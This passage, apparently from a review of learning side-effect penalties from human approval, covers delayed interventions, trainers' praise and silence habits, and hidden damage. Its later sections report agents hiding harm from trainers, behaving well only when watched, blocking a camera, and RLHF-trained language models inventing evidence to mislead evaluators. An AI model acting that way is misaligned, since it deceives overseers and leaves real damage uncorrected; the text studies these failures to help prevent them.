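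A window covering the whole day would include the right action but hardly identify it. If the robot made 2,000 moves and three of them crossed the rug, dividing the blame equally would give those three 0.15 per cent of it. Comparing days works better, because if stains appear only on days when the robot crossed the rug, then crossing the rug is probably the cause, although no single "bad" would show this.

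Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, use similar comparisons for supervisors who take over from a robot too late. If a supervisor grabs the controls just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on its path. An earlier method, EIL, marks a short window before each takeover as bad, but this can miss the original mistake when the takeover is late. When Zhu and colleagues extended the window to 30 steps, the method performed poorly, probably because many of those steps were harmless.

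In their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), supervisors rate afterwards how late they were. The scale runs from 1, for a takeover after a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that has already happened or that the supervisor can't prevent. The researchers reason that people usually know in hindsight roughly how late they were, but are bad at giving exact numbers.

LfDI assumes that a supervisor takes over once the total cost of the recent steps exceeds a threshold, and that a distracted supervisor has a higher threshold. A stretch of driving that ended in a takeover must then have cost more than any stretch that passed without one under the same or a lower threshold. The method learns a cost for each step that fits these comparisons:

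*P(stretch i cost more than stretch j) = e^(C_i) / (e^(C_i) + e^(C_j))*

*C_i* and *C_j* are the sums of the learned costs in each stretch. For example, a stretch of 27 pushes over floor and three over rug might end in a takeover, while a stretch of 30 pushes over floor does not. If a floor push has cost *f* and a rug push has cost *r*, then 27*f* + 3*r* > 30*f*, so *r* > *f*. This identifies rug as the more harmful surface without anyone pointing to a particular step.

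Human experts supervised simulated cars on a motorway, at a roundabout and at a junction. On the motorway, 34 per cent of LfDI's runs ended early because the car crashed or left the road, compared with 85 per cent for a method that only imitated the experts' corrections and 100 per cent for EIL. When the researchers replaced the experts' own reports of lateness with the level of lateness they had asked the experts to aim for, LfDI's figure rose to 58 per cent. LfDI's advantage was smaller at the roundabout and the junction. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid, where a program intervened instead of a person, the imitation method failed about three times as often after training on late interventions as after training on the same amount of prompt ones.

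LfDI can't be applied directly to approval and disapproval, because it also learns from what the experts did after taking over, and a trainer who only presses "good" or "bad" supplies no such actions. Without the part of the cost training that used the experts' actions, 99 per cent of the motorway runs ended early. The method also ignores mistakes made before its window, which is far too short to cover an afternoon.

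### Searching the recording

If the robot records its day, the owner can go back and label the action that caused the stain. Because the stain stays on the rug, the owner can find that action by first checking a picture of the rug from the middle of the day. If the rug is clean, the stain came later, and if not, it came earlier. Each picture halves the number of moves left to check, so 11 pictures are enough for 2,000 moves. This method requires a camera with a view of the rug and an effect that lasts, and it would not work for a noise that woke the baby.

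Zhu and colleagues likewise say that their questions about lateness can wait until they have collected all the data. Waiting can even improve a label. *RLHS* (2025) points out that users may be satisfied with a chatbot's advice when they receive it, even if the product they buy later fails to meet their needs. Similarly, a trainer who saw the box cross the rug at nine may have pressed "good" because no stain was visible yet. The evening's label should then replace the morning's instead of being averaged with it.

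### Reporting the damaged object

An owner who doesn't want to search could report the damage by tapping the rug on a map of the room. The robot would then check its log for every time it pushed a box there, which would cut the 2,000 candidates to three.

Businesses face the same problem with bookings. In *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026), customers may change or cancel an order between one and 14 days after placing it. The method assigns the resulting loss to the decision that led to the order, not to what the system was doing when the cancellation arrived. It also estimates the loss in advance with a model of customers' choices, so it can learn without waiting up to two weeks. But the origin of an order is known, whereas a stain could have come from any of the robot's three crossings or from a visitor's spilled wine.

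A causal model of how stains form could narrow this down. Say the robot pushed a dry box over the rug in the morning and a wet one in the afternoon, and the model gives a 2 per cent chance of a stain from the dry box and 40 per cent from the wet one. If exactly one of them left the stain, the probability that it was the wet box is

*(0.40 × 0.98) / (0.40 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.60) ≈ 0.97*

The robot should then assign nearly all the blame to what it did that afternoon. A designer who can supply this model could also have foreseen the stain, but not whether this owner would mind it. The robot would use the model to work out what caused the stain, and the owner's disapproval to learn that the stain matters. None of the side-effect experiments described so far combines the two.

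### When no single action is to blame

Even a perfectly timed signal misleads a robot if a whole sequence of actions causes the harm. In Srivastava and colleagues' box-pushing task, for example, the damage is mild if the robot has dirtied 1 to 25 per cent of the rug by the end of the task, and severe if it has dirtied more.

On a rug of 40 squares, the damage becomes severe when the eleventh square gets dirty. A lenient trainer, who objects only to severe damage, presses "bad" at that moment. If the robot learns a separate penalty for each square, it records 10 for the eleventh and 0 for the others, and next time it can dirty a different square instead. If it has one feature for all rug, it averages one 10 and ten 0s, which gives about 0.9 per push. A harmless crossing of three squares then has a penalty of 2.7. The penalty is 9.1 for ten squares and 10 for eleven, so it hardly changes at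 the point where the trainer starts to object.

The robot needs some memory of what it has done. Recording whether each of 40 squares is clean or dirty would multiply the number of states by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Srivastava and colleagues instead learn a finite-state controller, a small machine that is always in one of a few nodes. After every step, it stays in its node or moves to another, depending on yes-or-no observations such as whether the robot is pushing the box over the rug. One node might come to represent "rug still clean" and another "a lot of rug dirtied". At the end of the journey, the controller predicts no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.

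The training data are complete journeys, each labelled with the worst side effect that occurred. The trainer does not have to identify which step was at fault, so it makes no difference whether they respond at once or at the end of the trip. The learning algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating which nodes the controller probably passed through on each journey and adjusting the probabilities of moving between nodes to make the labels more likely.

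With 75 training journeys in the box task, a controller with four nodes predicted the right category for 67 per cent of new journeys, and one with eight nodes did so for 91 per cent. In the driving task, a controller with seven nodes reached 89 per cent with 300 training journeys.

The planner then treats each combination of node and ordinary state as a state of its own, so eight nodes multiply the number of states by only eight. It looks for the policy with the best task performance that keeps each kind of side effect below a limit and the total loss to the task within the slack. In the tests, Srivastava and colleagues set the limits to zero and ran each policy 10,000 times in simulation:

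| Method | Box task, severe side effects | Driving task, severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| No learning about side effects | 95% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Penalty learned from approval of single actions | 94–95% | 94–99% |
| Finite-state controller | 0% with a slack of 20% or 25% | 0% with a slack of 15%, 20% or 25% |

With a slack of 15 per cent in the box task, the controller method found no policy at all.

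The comparison doesn't show how much the controller's memory contributed, because the older planner was also held back by its separate limit on the loss from each action. Srivastava and colleagues demonstrated the limit's effect in a tiny room where wrapping the box meant a loss of 5 and the slack was also 5. Their planner wrapped the box, while the older one dirtied the rug even with a perfect model of the side effects. The older planner also failed in the larger tasks when every side effect came from a single action and memory was unnecessary. The box task didn't require counting dirty squares, because the limit on even mild damage was zero and the robot could wrap the box before crossing the rug.

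The designers also have to supply the controller with suitable observations. If none of these concerns rugs, the controller cannot keep track of dirty squares, however many nodes it has. The labels came from simulation, and Srivastava and colleagues leave handling errors in the data to future work. An owner who gives one verdict each evening would need two and a half months to label 75 journeys and most of a year to label 300.

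## How people really give feedback

In the side-effect experiments, a program supplied the approval, and it answered the five-hundredth question as reliably as the first. Few people would judge their robot's behavior every evening for a year. They encourage learners that are doing badly, try to steer them, and often stop responding. Most studies of these habits involve cakes, mazes and chat rooms rather than side effects such as damaged rugs, but the habits matter for learning penalties because a robot has to interpret what it means when nobody comments on its actions.

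### More praise than the agent has earned

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The trainers could teach her only by dragging the mouse up to send a positive reward or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards, and all but one succeeded.

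On average, 69.8 per cent of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers favoured praise even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still failing, which counted against the researchers' first assumption that she had earned it by improving. The researchers suggest instead that trainers may have wanted to encourage her, and several trainers said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. The researchers also suggest that trainers may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie's learning algorithm didn't react to them at once, so she seemed to ignore them.

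Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same tendency in their records of 27 people training Tetris agents and 19 training Mountain Car agents. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave more positive than negative reward.

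The balance of positive and negative feedback can change, though, because people seem to use whichever signal gets results. The Deep COACH trainers sent mostly negative signals, and so did most of the people who trained the most far-sighted agents in a later experiment by Knox and Stone. One trainer in that experiment reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked.

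Encouragement can lower a learned penalty. Suppose a trainer presses "bad" after a share *p* of the pushes over the rug, and "good" after a share *g* because the robot is at least getting somewhere. A learner that uses only the pushes with a signal fits their average:

*penalty = k · p / (p + g)*

With *k* = 10, *p* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.2, the penalty is 7.5. If the trainer encourages the robot as often as they object, the penalty falls to 5, and the robot treats the wool rug no more carefully than a doormat.

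### Why a praised agent may never finish

Excess praise causes a worse problem when an agent adds up its rewards, because the agent may earn more by going in circles than by finishing its task, as in the garden experiments. Knox and Stone tested this with agents that were learning while people trained them.

Their task was a small maze with 30 squares, whose shortest path to the goal took 19 moves. They randomly assigned trainers to agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and analysed the results from 42 trainers. Agents with higher discount factors, which are more far-sighted, reached the goal less often. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than any that did. For 35 of the 42 trainers, there was at least one loop of moves for which the feedback added up to more than zero. *Learning Non-Myopically from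 Human-Generated Reward*, an earlier paper by Knox and Stone on the same experiment, gives this share as 66.7 per cent. The later article gives that figure for trainers whose feedback was mostly positive, so Knox and Stone may have confused the two in the earlier paper.

A short-sighted agent avoids the problem, but it learns only what to do at each step. The researchers therefore made the task continuous, sending an agent that reached the goal straight back to the start, where it could earn more praise. With 107 new trainers, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 now did at least as well as short-sighted ones. They also seemed to have learned where the goal was. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with this discount factor found another way, while none with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

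This solution worked only when the agent could update its estimates for the whole maze many times per move. A version that concentrated on nearby squares needed an average of 272 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the version that updated the whole maze. Knox and Stone suspect that praise raised the value of familiar squares above that of unvisited ones, which was still zero. A robot might keep crossing the rug for the same reason. If its trainer has praised the direct route for its speed, that route has a positive value, while the route around the rug stays at zero until the robot tries it.

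A penalty function that records "good" as 0 is safe from these loops, because the robot gains nothing by repeating an action with zero penalty. It would lose this protection if a designer recorded strong praise as a negative penalty to use the extra information.

### Feedback about the next action

Some signals that look like judgments are suggestions. Sophie's trainers could click on an object to show that their message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many people used them to point out what Sophie should pick up next. For eight trainers, fewer than half of these messages concerned the object that Sophie had last used. Of the 18 trainers, 15 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues argue that this could only be guidance, because leaving the object there was not part of baking the cake.

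The owner of a box-pushing robot might click "good" on the bare floor to show it where to go while the box is still on the rug. A learner that credits feedback to the latest action would then record approval for pushing the box on the rug. Faster responses from trainers would not help, because the click refers to an action the robot has not taken yet.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2007) report experiments with a robot and a computer game in which negative feedback concerned both the agent's past action and what the trainer intended it to do next. So a "bad" on the rug could mean that the robot shouldn't have gone there, that it should leave now, or both. The difference matters little if the robot leaves the rug and stays away, but it matters more if the trainer presses "bad" to make the robot turn round before it reaches the rug, because the penalty method then assigns the penalty to the bare floor.

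A separate "go there" control would keep suggestions out of the penalties, but it would need to have a noticeable effect. Sophie's algorithm ignored which object a message was about, and many trainers who tried clicking on objects early on later stopped. In interviews, several said that clicking didn't seem to work.

### Why trainers go quiet

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes the longest record of people training an agent. The agent was Cobot, a program in the text-based chat community LambdaMOO. Every few minutes, Cobot could suggest a topic, introduce two people, start a word game, comment on the group or keep quiet. Users could reward or punish it, and it also counted hugs and spankings as weaker rewards and punishments.

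In five months, Cobot chose 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, so roughly 95 per cent of its choices drew no response. Feedback also became rarer over time, even from two dedicated users whose preferences Cobot had learned to follow. Isbell and colleagues consider average reward a poor measure of success here, partly because users got bored and partly because satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback of either kind.

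Feedback can also become more frequent during training. Sophie's trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. By the third quarter, many were giving about one reward per action or more. Thomaz and colleagues had expected the rate to fall. They think the trainers gave more feedback once they realised it was working.

When feedback does decline, there are at least three possible explanations, and they have different consequences for a stain that the robot makes for the first time in its third month:

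| Why feedback declined | Likely response to a new stain |
|---|---|
| The trainer is tired | Less likely to respond, even if the stain is severe |
| The trainer is satisfied | Likely to object to a severe stain, but may let a mild one pass |
| The trainer expects more of the robot | May object to a mild stain that would once have earned praise |

The Deep COACH study gives some evidence that trainers' feedback declines because they are satisfied rather than exhausted. Late in the patrol task, the agent sometimes forgot what it had learned. The trainers gave more feedback to correct it, then almost stopped once it was patrolling properly again. Exhausted trainers would probably not have responded so readily. But Arumugam and colleagues trained the agents themselves, so they had a strong reason to keep paying attention.

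Changed expectations explain why praise for a good habit fades, as it did in the eight-day garden study. They don't explain why people would ignore a new fault, since an owner with higher standards should object more often. A drop in total feedback is therefore hard to interpret, because praise for clean pushes can disappear while the owner still objects to every stain. A robot should track how often people respond to harmful actions, not how often they press any button.

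None of these studies isolated the effect of fatigue. The first maze experiment lasted at most 300 moves of 0.8 seconds, or four minutes. Knox and Stone also excluded anyone who gave fewer than two signals per 100 moves, which they took as a failure to follow the instructions. That is sensible when comparing algorithms, but it removes the quietest trainers from the data, and a household robot would have to learn from quiet owners too.

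An experiment could separate these explanations by letting people train a robot until they stop giving feedback, then staging the same obvious fault twice, once immediately and once after a day's rest. A tired trainer should object only the second time. A satisfied trainer should object both times, and a trainer with higher standards should object more strongly than in the first week. The garden experiments came close to this test, because the dog's script made it misbehave after days of good conduct, but nobody varied how rested the trainers were.

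### How learners interpret silence

Algorithms differ in how they treat pushes that draw no response, a choice that is easy to overlook. The original TAMER skips them. The maze agents in Knox and Stone's article also use TAMER's model of human reward, but they start each action's label at 0 and update the model whether or not a signal arrives, so silence counts as neutral. Deep COACH groups steps that get no response with the next signal, so an unanswered push just before a "bad" gets part of the blame. The correction method that Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated treats the lack of an interruption as acceptance.

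In a penalty function, zero means "good", so a designer who labels silence as 0 counts it as approval, perhaps without intending to. Zero would be neutral on a scale from −1 (disapproval) to +1 (approval), but a penalty function has no neutral value.

To see the effect, suppose that the trainer responds to a harmful push with probability *p*, and that the robot then records *k*. Otherwise it records 0. A regression picks the penalty *x* that minimises the expected squared error:

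*p(k − x)² + (1 − p)x²*

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2*p*(*k* − *x*) + 2(1 − *p*)*x* = 0, and so

*x = pk*

With more data, the fitted penalty gets closer to *pk* rather than *k*. If *k* = 10 and a trainer objects to nine in ten harmful pushes, the penalty is 9. If that trainer later objects to only three in ten, a side effect the robot first encounters then gets a penalty of 3, a third of the penalty for an equally serious one from the first week.

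For example, suppose the robot stains the rug in its first week and starts scraping a painted door frame in its third month. The owner considers one scrape as bad as one stain, but the robot learns a penalty of 9 for the stain and 3 for the scrape. Given a choice between one push over the rug and two scrapes, it compares 9 with 6 and scrapes the door frame twice, which does double the damage. A planner with a slack makes the same mistake, because it also compares total penalties.

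The two planners behave differently when the way round is completely clean. The planner with a slack still takes it if the slack allows, since any positive penalty is worse than zero. The weighted-sum planner takes the 30-move way round only if the direct route's 12 moves and three penalties add up to more than 30. That means 12 + 3 × 10*p* > 30, so *p* must be above 0.6. If the learner favours recent data, as Knox and Stone recommend for trainers whose standards change, the rug's penalty falls as the response rate falls, and the robot eventually goes back to the rug.

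This happens only if the robot keeps encountering the side effect. If it stops crossing the rug while the trainer is still attentive, it gets no updates from silence there, and the penalty stays at 9. The effects most at risk are those the robot first encounters late or can't avoid.

Ignoring silence causes a different problem. If an owner objects to every stain but never praises a clean push, all the labels are "bad" and come from the rug. The owner's silence is then the only evidence that the bare floor is harmless. A random forest trained only on the labels predicts a penalty of 10 for every push, including those over bare floor. The direct route, with 12 pushes, totals 120, while the way round totals 300, so the robot crosses the rug.

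### Treating silence as evidence

Advise, the method of Griffith and colleagues (2013), deals with feedback that is occasionally wrong. It assumes that each label is correct with probability *C*, independently of the others. Let Δ be the number of "good" labels for an action minus the number of "bad" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

*P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)*

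If *C* is 0.8 and the rug has received three "bads" and one "good", Δ is −2 and the probability that crossing the rug is right is about 6 per cent, so one encouraging "good" does limited harm. Silence leaves Δ unchanged. When a trainer goes quiet, the robot learns nothing new, but earlier feedback still counts as much as before.

According to Arumugam and colleagues, Advise and a later method, SABL, treat feedback as a label of whether an action is optimal. Neither method directly estimates how large the penalty for damage should be. After ten "bads" for crossing the doormat and two for breaking an heirloom, Advise is more certain that crossing the doormat is wrong, even though breaking the heirloom is the more serious loss.

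Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) also uses silence as evidence. Loftin and colleagues observe that some trainers praise good actions and ignore bad ones, while others criticize bad actions and ignore good ones. Silence can therefore mean that an action was good or bad, depending on the trainer.

The model has two steps. The trainer first judges whether the action is right, and gets this wrong with probability *ε*. The trainer then stays silent with probability *μ⁺* if they judged it right, or *μ⁻* if they judged it wrong. This gives

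*P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻*

*P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻*

The learner compares the two probabilities. The table uses *ε* = 0.1 and an action that was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand:

| Trainer's habit | *μ⁺* | *μ⁻* | Probability that the action is right after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly objects | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
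| Does both equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

When the owner never praises clean pushes, the robot can now learn from that silence that bare floor is harmless. One version of the algorithm also estimates the trainer's habits while it learns the task, so nobody has to specify them in advance.

The method is less reliable if the owner's habits change. Suppose the robot has learned the first row of the table, but the owner now objects to only three faults in ten, so *μ⁻* has risen from 0.1 to 0.7. The robot scrapes the door frame three times and the owner does nothing. Under the old habits, each silence multiplies the odds that scraping is acceptable by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, so after three silences the robot is 99 per cent sure. Under the new habits, each silence multiplies the odds by only 0.88/0.72, or about 1.2, so the robot should be about 65 per cent sure. A robot with an outdated estimate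 of the owner's habits can therefore do worse by treating silence as evidence than by ignoring it.

### Keeping trainers involved

If people stop giving feedback because it seems pointless, the robot should show them that their feedback has an effect. Isbell and colleagues gave each user a separate model partly so that Cobot would learn quickly, since they thought users would lose interest if their training had no visible effect. Thomaz and colleagues planned to let Sophie undo an action after negative feedback, for example by putting down something she had just picked up. When a robot can't undo the damage, as with a stain on a rug, it can still respond by backing off the rug.

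Arumugam and colleagues designed Deep COACH to be responsive to feedback. It keeps the probabilities of its actions close together, so a few signals are enough to change which one it takes. This lets a trainer correct it quickly, but a few mistaken signals can probably also undo a good habit. If a robot has just learned to avoid the rug, two or three "goods" at the wrong moment might be enough to send it back onto the rug.

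Another option is to give trainers more information. Knox and Stone cite a 2013 extension of TAMER by Li and colleagues that showed people either how confident the agent was in its actions or how well it had performed. These displays changed how much feedback people gave and how well the agents learned. A robot could show its owner a count of recent stains, but the studies above give no evidence that this would keep people watching for new kinds of damage.

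Shorter sessions should help tired trainers but would do less for satisfied ones, who may see no reason to start another session with a robot that behaves well. It might be better to ask trainers for ten minutes of attention when the furniture changes or the robot starts a new job, because unfamiliar side effects are most likely then.

### Correcting for missing answers

If the robot knows how often the owner responds to harmful actions, it can correct the penalty by dividing by that rate. For example, an average penalty of 3 and a response rate of 0.3 give a corrected penalty of 3/0.3 = 10. But the robot can't work out the rate from the same feedback, because an average of 3 could come from an owner who misses seven stains in ten, or from an attentive owner who minds only three pushes in ten, perhaps because the box is sometimes wet.

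To measure the rate, the robot needs events that the owner is known to dislike. It could mix clips of old stains in with new clips, which would leave nothing extra to clean. With 20 such checks and a true rate of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.1. An estimate one standard error too low would give a corrected penalty of 15, and an estimate one standard error too high would give 7.5. The owner may also watch clips more carefully than they watch the robot, and people probably respond more often to serious damage than to mild damage. A rate measured with doormats would then be too low for a broken heirloom, which would make the heirloom's penalty too high.

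Mixing the order of events takes less effort. If the robot encounters rugs and door frames in random order while the response rate falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3, the average rate for both is about 0.6. Both penalties come out near 6 instead of 10, but the robot no longer mistakes a late side effect for a mild one. It can then compare two routes that both cause side effects, but a weighted sum of penalties and moves will still be off because the penalties are too low.

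Asking the owner directly is the most reliable way to deal with silence, because the robot can tell an unanswered question from an approved action. But questions take up the owner's time, and the answers may be less informative than volunteered feedback, as they were when people worked beside a robot. The robot could save its questions for cases where the answer matters most, such as the first time it scrapes a door frame and nobody responds.

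Direct questions are the only one of these remedies tested on side effects in the studies described here. A program answered every question in those tests, so they show how useful complete answers are, but not how many questions a person would answer. Neither Advise nor SABL was designed to estimate penalties.

A small study could fill part of this gap. People could supervise a robot for several weeks while it caused equally serious side effects at different times. The researchers could then compare the penalties learned from feedback people volunteered with those learned from their answers to occasional questions. The side effects would have to be easy to notice, because a response rate measured on visible stains doesn't apply to a scratch under the rug.

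## Side effects the trainer never sees

Some damage stays out of view however carefully the trainer watches. When an agent slides a box across a rug, a loose nail in the box can scratch the floorboards underneath. A software agent that tidies a folder may delete the only copy of a file, while the trainer sees a tidy folder. A delivery robot may block a wheelchair user's path several streets away from its owner. In each case the trainer has no reason to press "bad", and may press "good" because the job looks well done.

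### How hidden harm gets a lower penalty

Suppose a robot can choose between two routes. One dirties a doormat in full view of the trainer, with a true penalty of 5. The other scratches the boards under the rug, with a true penalty of 10, but the trainer notices only one scratch in five, when a corner of the rug happens to be folded back. The trainer grades any damage they see accurately. If silence counts as approval, the learned penalty is the true one multiplied by the share of cases in which the trainer objects, as it was for the trainer who went quiet:

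*doormat: 1 × 5 = 5*

*boards: 0.2 × 10 = 2*

The robot therefore scratches the boards, which does twice as much damage. It makes this choice whenever the trainer notices fewer than half of the scratches. If the trainer can signal only "good" or "bad" and each "bad" counts as 10, the robot learns a penalty of 10 for the doormat and 2 for the boards, so it chooses whichever damage the trainer notices less often.

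The robot picks the option with the lower penalty, and penalties are lower where people see less, so it can hide side effects without intending to. Its calculation doesn't represent the trainer or what the trainer can see. If its state description does include whether someone is in the room, it may learn a penalty of 10 for scratching the floor when someone is there and 0 when it is alone. It would then behave well only when someone was watching, still without any aim to mislead.

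Ignoring silence may not help, because a trainer who sees a clean rug may praise the push, and four "goods" and one "bad" again average 2. More feedback of the same kind only makes the robot more certain of this wrong number. The standard error falls from 0.4 after 100 pushes to 0.04 after 10,000. A second trainer on the same sofa would miss the same scratches.

### A hand in front of the camera

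In an early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function that explained the choices, and the agent trained on the predicted rewards.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help evaluators judge depth. This was a task failure rather than a side effect, but an action with a hidden side effect can earn approval in the same way. The fix also depended on the researchers knowing what the evaluators had misjudged, so a similar fix isn't possible for damage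 that nobody suspects.

The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalise large torques, which are twisting forces in the joints. They removed those penalties because a human supervisor can't see torques directly. That was reasonable in an experiment on learning from people, but the owner of a real robot may care about worn-out motors, and the robot wouldn't learn to avoid wearing them out from people's comparisons of clips if the strain didn't show.

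### Judging by appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when people compare behaviour that they see only in part. In their model, the agent has full access to the state. The person sees an observation *o* and forms a belief *B* about which sequence of states produced it. The chance that the person prefers one observation to another is

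*P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])*

Here *G* is the true return of a sequence of states, and *(B·G)(o)* is its average over the sequences the person thinks may have happened. As before, *σ* is the logistic function, and *β* sets how consistently the person chooses.

A standard learner ignores the belief and assumes that the person saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that, if each state always produces the same observation, even unlimited data leads such a learner to maximise *G_obs*, the return that the person would estimate from what they see. They define two errors for a sequence *s*:

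*overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))*

*underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))*

Suppose the trainer sees a clean rug and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the boards beneath it are scratched, so they estimate the return at 0.1 × (−10) = −1. If the robot did scratch the boards, the true return is −10 and the overestimation error is 9. The trainer correctly estimates the return of the doormat route at −5, so its error is zero. The learner chooses the higher estimated return and scratches the boards. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than a reference policy and has a higher average overestimation error.

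A suspicious trainer causes a different problem. Suppose the box has felt pads and does no harm, but the trainer puts the chance of a scratch at 60 per cent, so a harmless crossing looks like −6 to the trainer. The robot can use four moves to lift the rug and show the boards. Its true return falls from 0 to −4, but its apparent return rises from −6 to −4, so it lifts the rug on every trip. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the average underestimation error but also lowers the true return. The trainer in this model has no memory, whereas a real owner might stop worrying after a few inspections.

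According to the main theorem, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that doesn't look optimal. Neither term's definition refers to the agent's intentions.

In one of the paper's examples, a software assistant can suppress error messages during an installation, and the evaluator reads only the log. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a missing message, the assistant learns to suppress error messages.

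### Modelling what the trainer can see

A learner might do better if it knew exactly what the trainer sees and believes. But the trainer's estimate of −1 for the clean-looking rug is an average, with weights of 0.9 for intact boards and 0.1 for scratched ones, and many pairs of values have that average:

| Value of intact boards | Value of scratched boards | Trainer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1 |
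| −1 | −1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) = −1 |
| −2 | +8 | 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8 = −1 |

All three rows lead to the same feedback about the clean-looking rug, but under the last row the robot should scratch the boards whenever it can. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that feedback determines the true returns only up to a constant and a set of changes they call the ambiguity. This set contains the changes that average to zero under the person's beliefs and that some reward function could produce. None of these changes affects the feedback, so no amount of feedback of the same kind can rule them out.

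The ambiguity sometimes disappears. Suppose the robot once scratched bare boards in full view, and the trainer graded this at −10. If the robot can assume that a scratch is equally bad under a rug, then intact boards must be worth 0. One visible scratch elsewhere is therefore more useful than many grades of a clean rug.

In small simulations with a synthetic evaluator, a learner given the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases, while the standard learner never found it. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. Outside a simulation, somebody would have to specify or learn what each person believes about everything they can't see. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only people's expectations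 about the features that matter to them.

A simpler correction would be to discard verdicts on pushes outside the trainer's line of sight. The robot would then learn the full penalty of 10 for scratching the boards from the one scratch in five that the trainer saw. But it would have to know which verdicts to discard, and tracking where the trainer looks isn't enough, because a trainer looking straight at the rug still can't see the boards under it.

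### More convincing but no more correct

Evaluators can also miss a visible fault if they don't have time to find it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

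The researchers compared models before and after RLHF training. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. A pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests.

Training raised human approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the questions and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness hardly improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with the first reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the second. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers and wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests despite containing errors.

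Nobody had instructed or rewarded the models specifically to mislead. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that was nearly perfect at spotting a model trained to write flawed code, and it did no better than chance on these models. The result may not carry over to household robots, because training used automatic stand-ins for human approval and the errors were failures at the task rather than side effects. But it shows that optimising for what evaluators usually check can make the remaining faults harder for them to find.

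An agent can also obstruct the view itself, as the far-sighted agent in the MONA experiments did when it blocked the camera.

### Side effects on what people believe

An evaluator who accepts a wrong answer forms a false belief. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2022) use the term "epistemic side effect" for an unintended change in what people or other agents know or believe. A robot can create a false belief, or cause ignorance by moving someone's things to a place they don't know about. Even a true belief can be a negative side effect, for example if an assistant reveals a surprise party.

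Approval is poorly suited to teaching an agent to avoid causing false beliefs, because the person who holds one doesn't know it is false. If a robot knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign, a trainer who comes in later sees what looks like an ordinary kitchen and may press "good".

Klassen and colleagues therefore use a model of the affected person instead of feedback. When the robot finishes its task, its reward for the last step becomes

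*r′ = α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]*

The first term is the robot's ordinary reward, *r*, weighted by *α₁*. In the second term, *V(h, s)* is how well the person can expect to do from the final state *s*, given their observations *h*. The robot averages this value over the different things the person may want. The discount factor is *γ*, and *α₂* sets how much the person's prospects count.

In a simulated kitchen, the robot took the shortest path and knocked over the sign, and the person then slipped and lost 10 points. With the new reward, the robot went around the sign and lost 2 points for the detour. A robot that used the same reward but assumed the person could see everything still knocked the sign over, because someone who can see the water doesn't need a sign. The calculation therefore has to include what the person can observe as well as their interests.

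The researchers wrote the simulated people's behaviour by hand for five small scenarios. The reward also discourages false beliefs only if they make the person worse off, and it can favour ignorance. In one scenario, the robot closed a cupboard so that the person wouldn't find expired food and eat it. That seems helpful, but some people would rather know about the food.

### The Medicare portal

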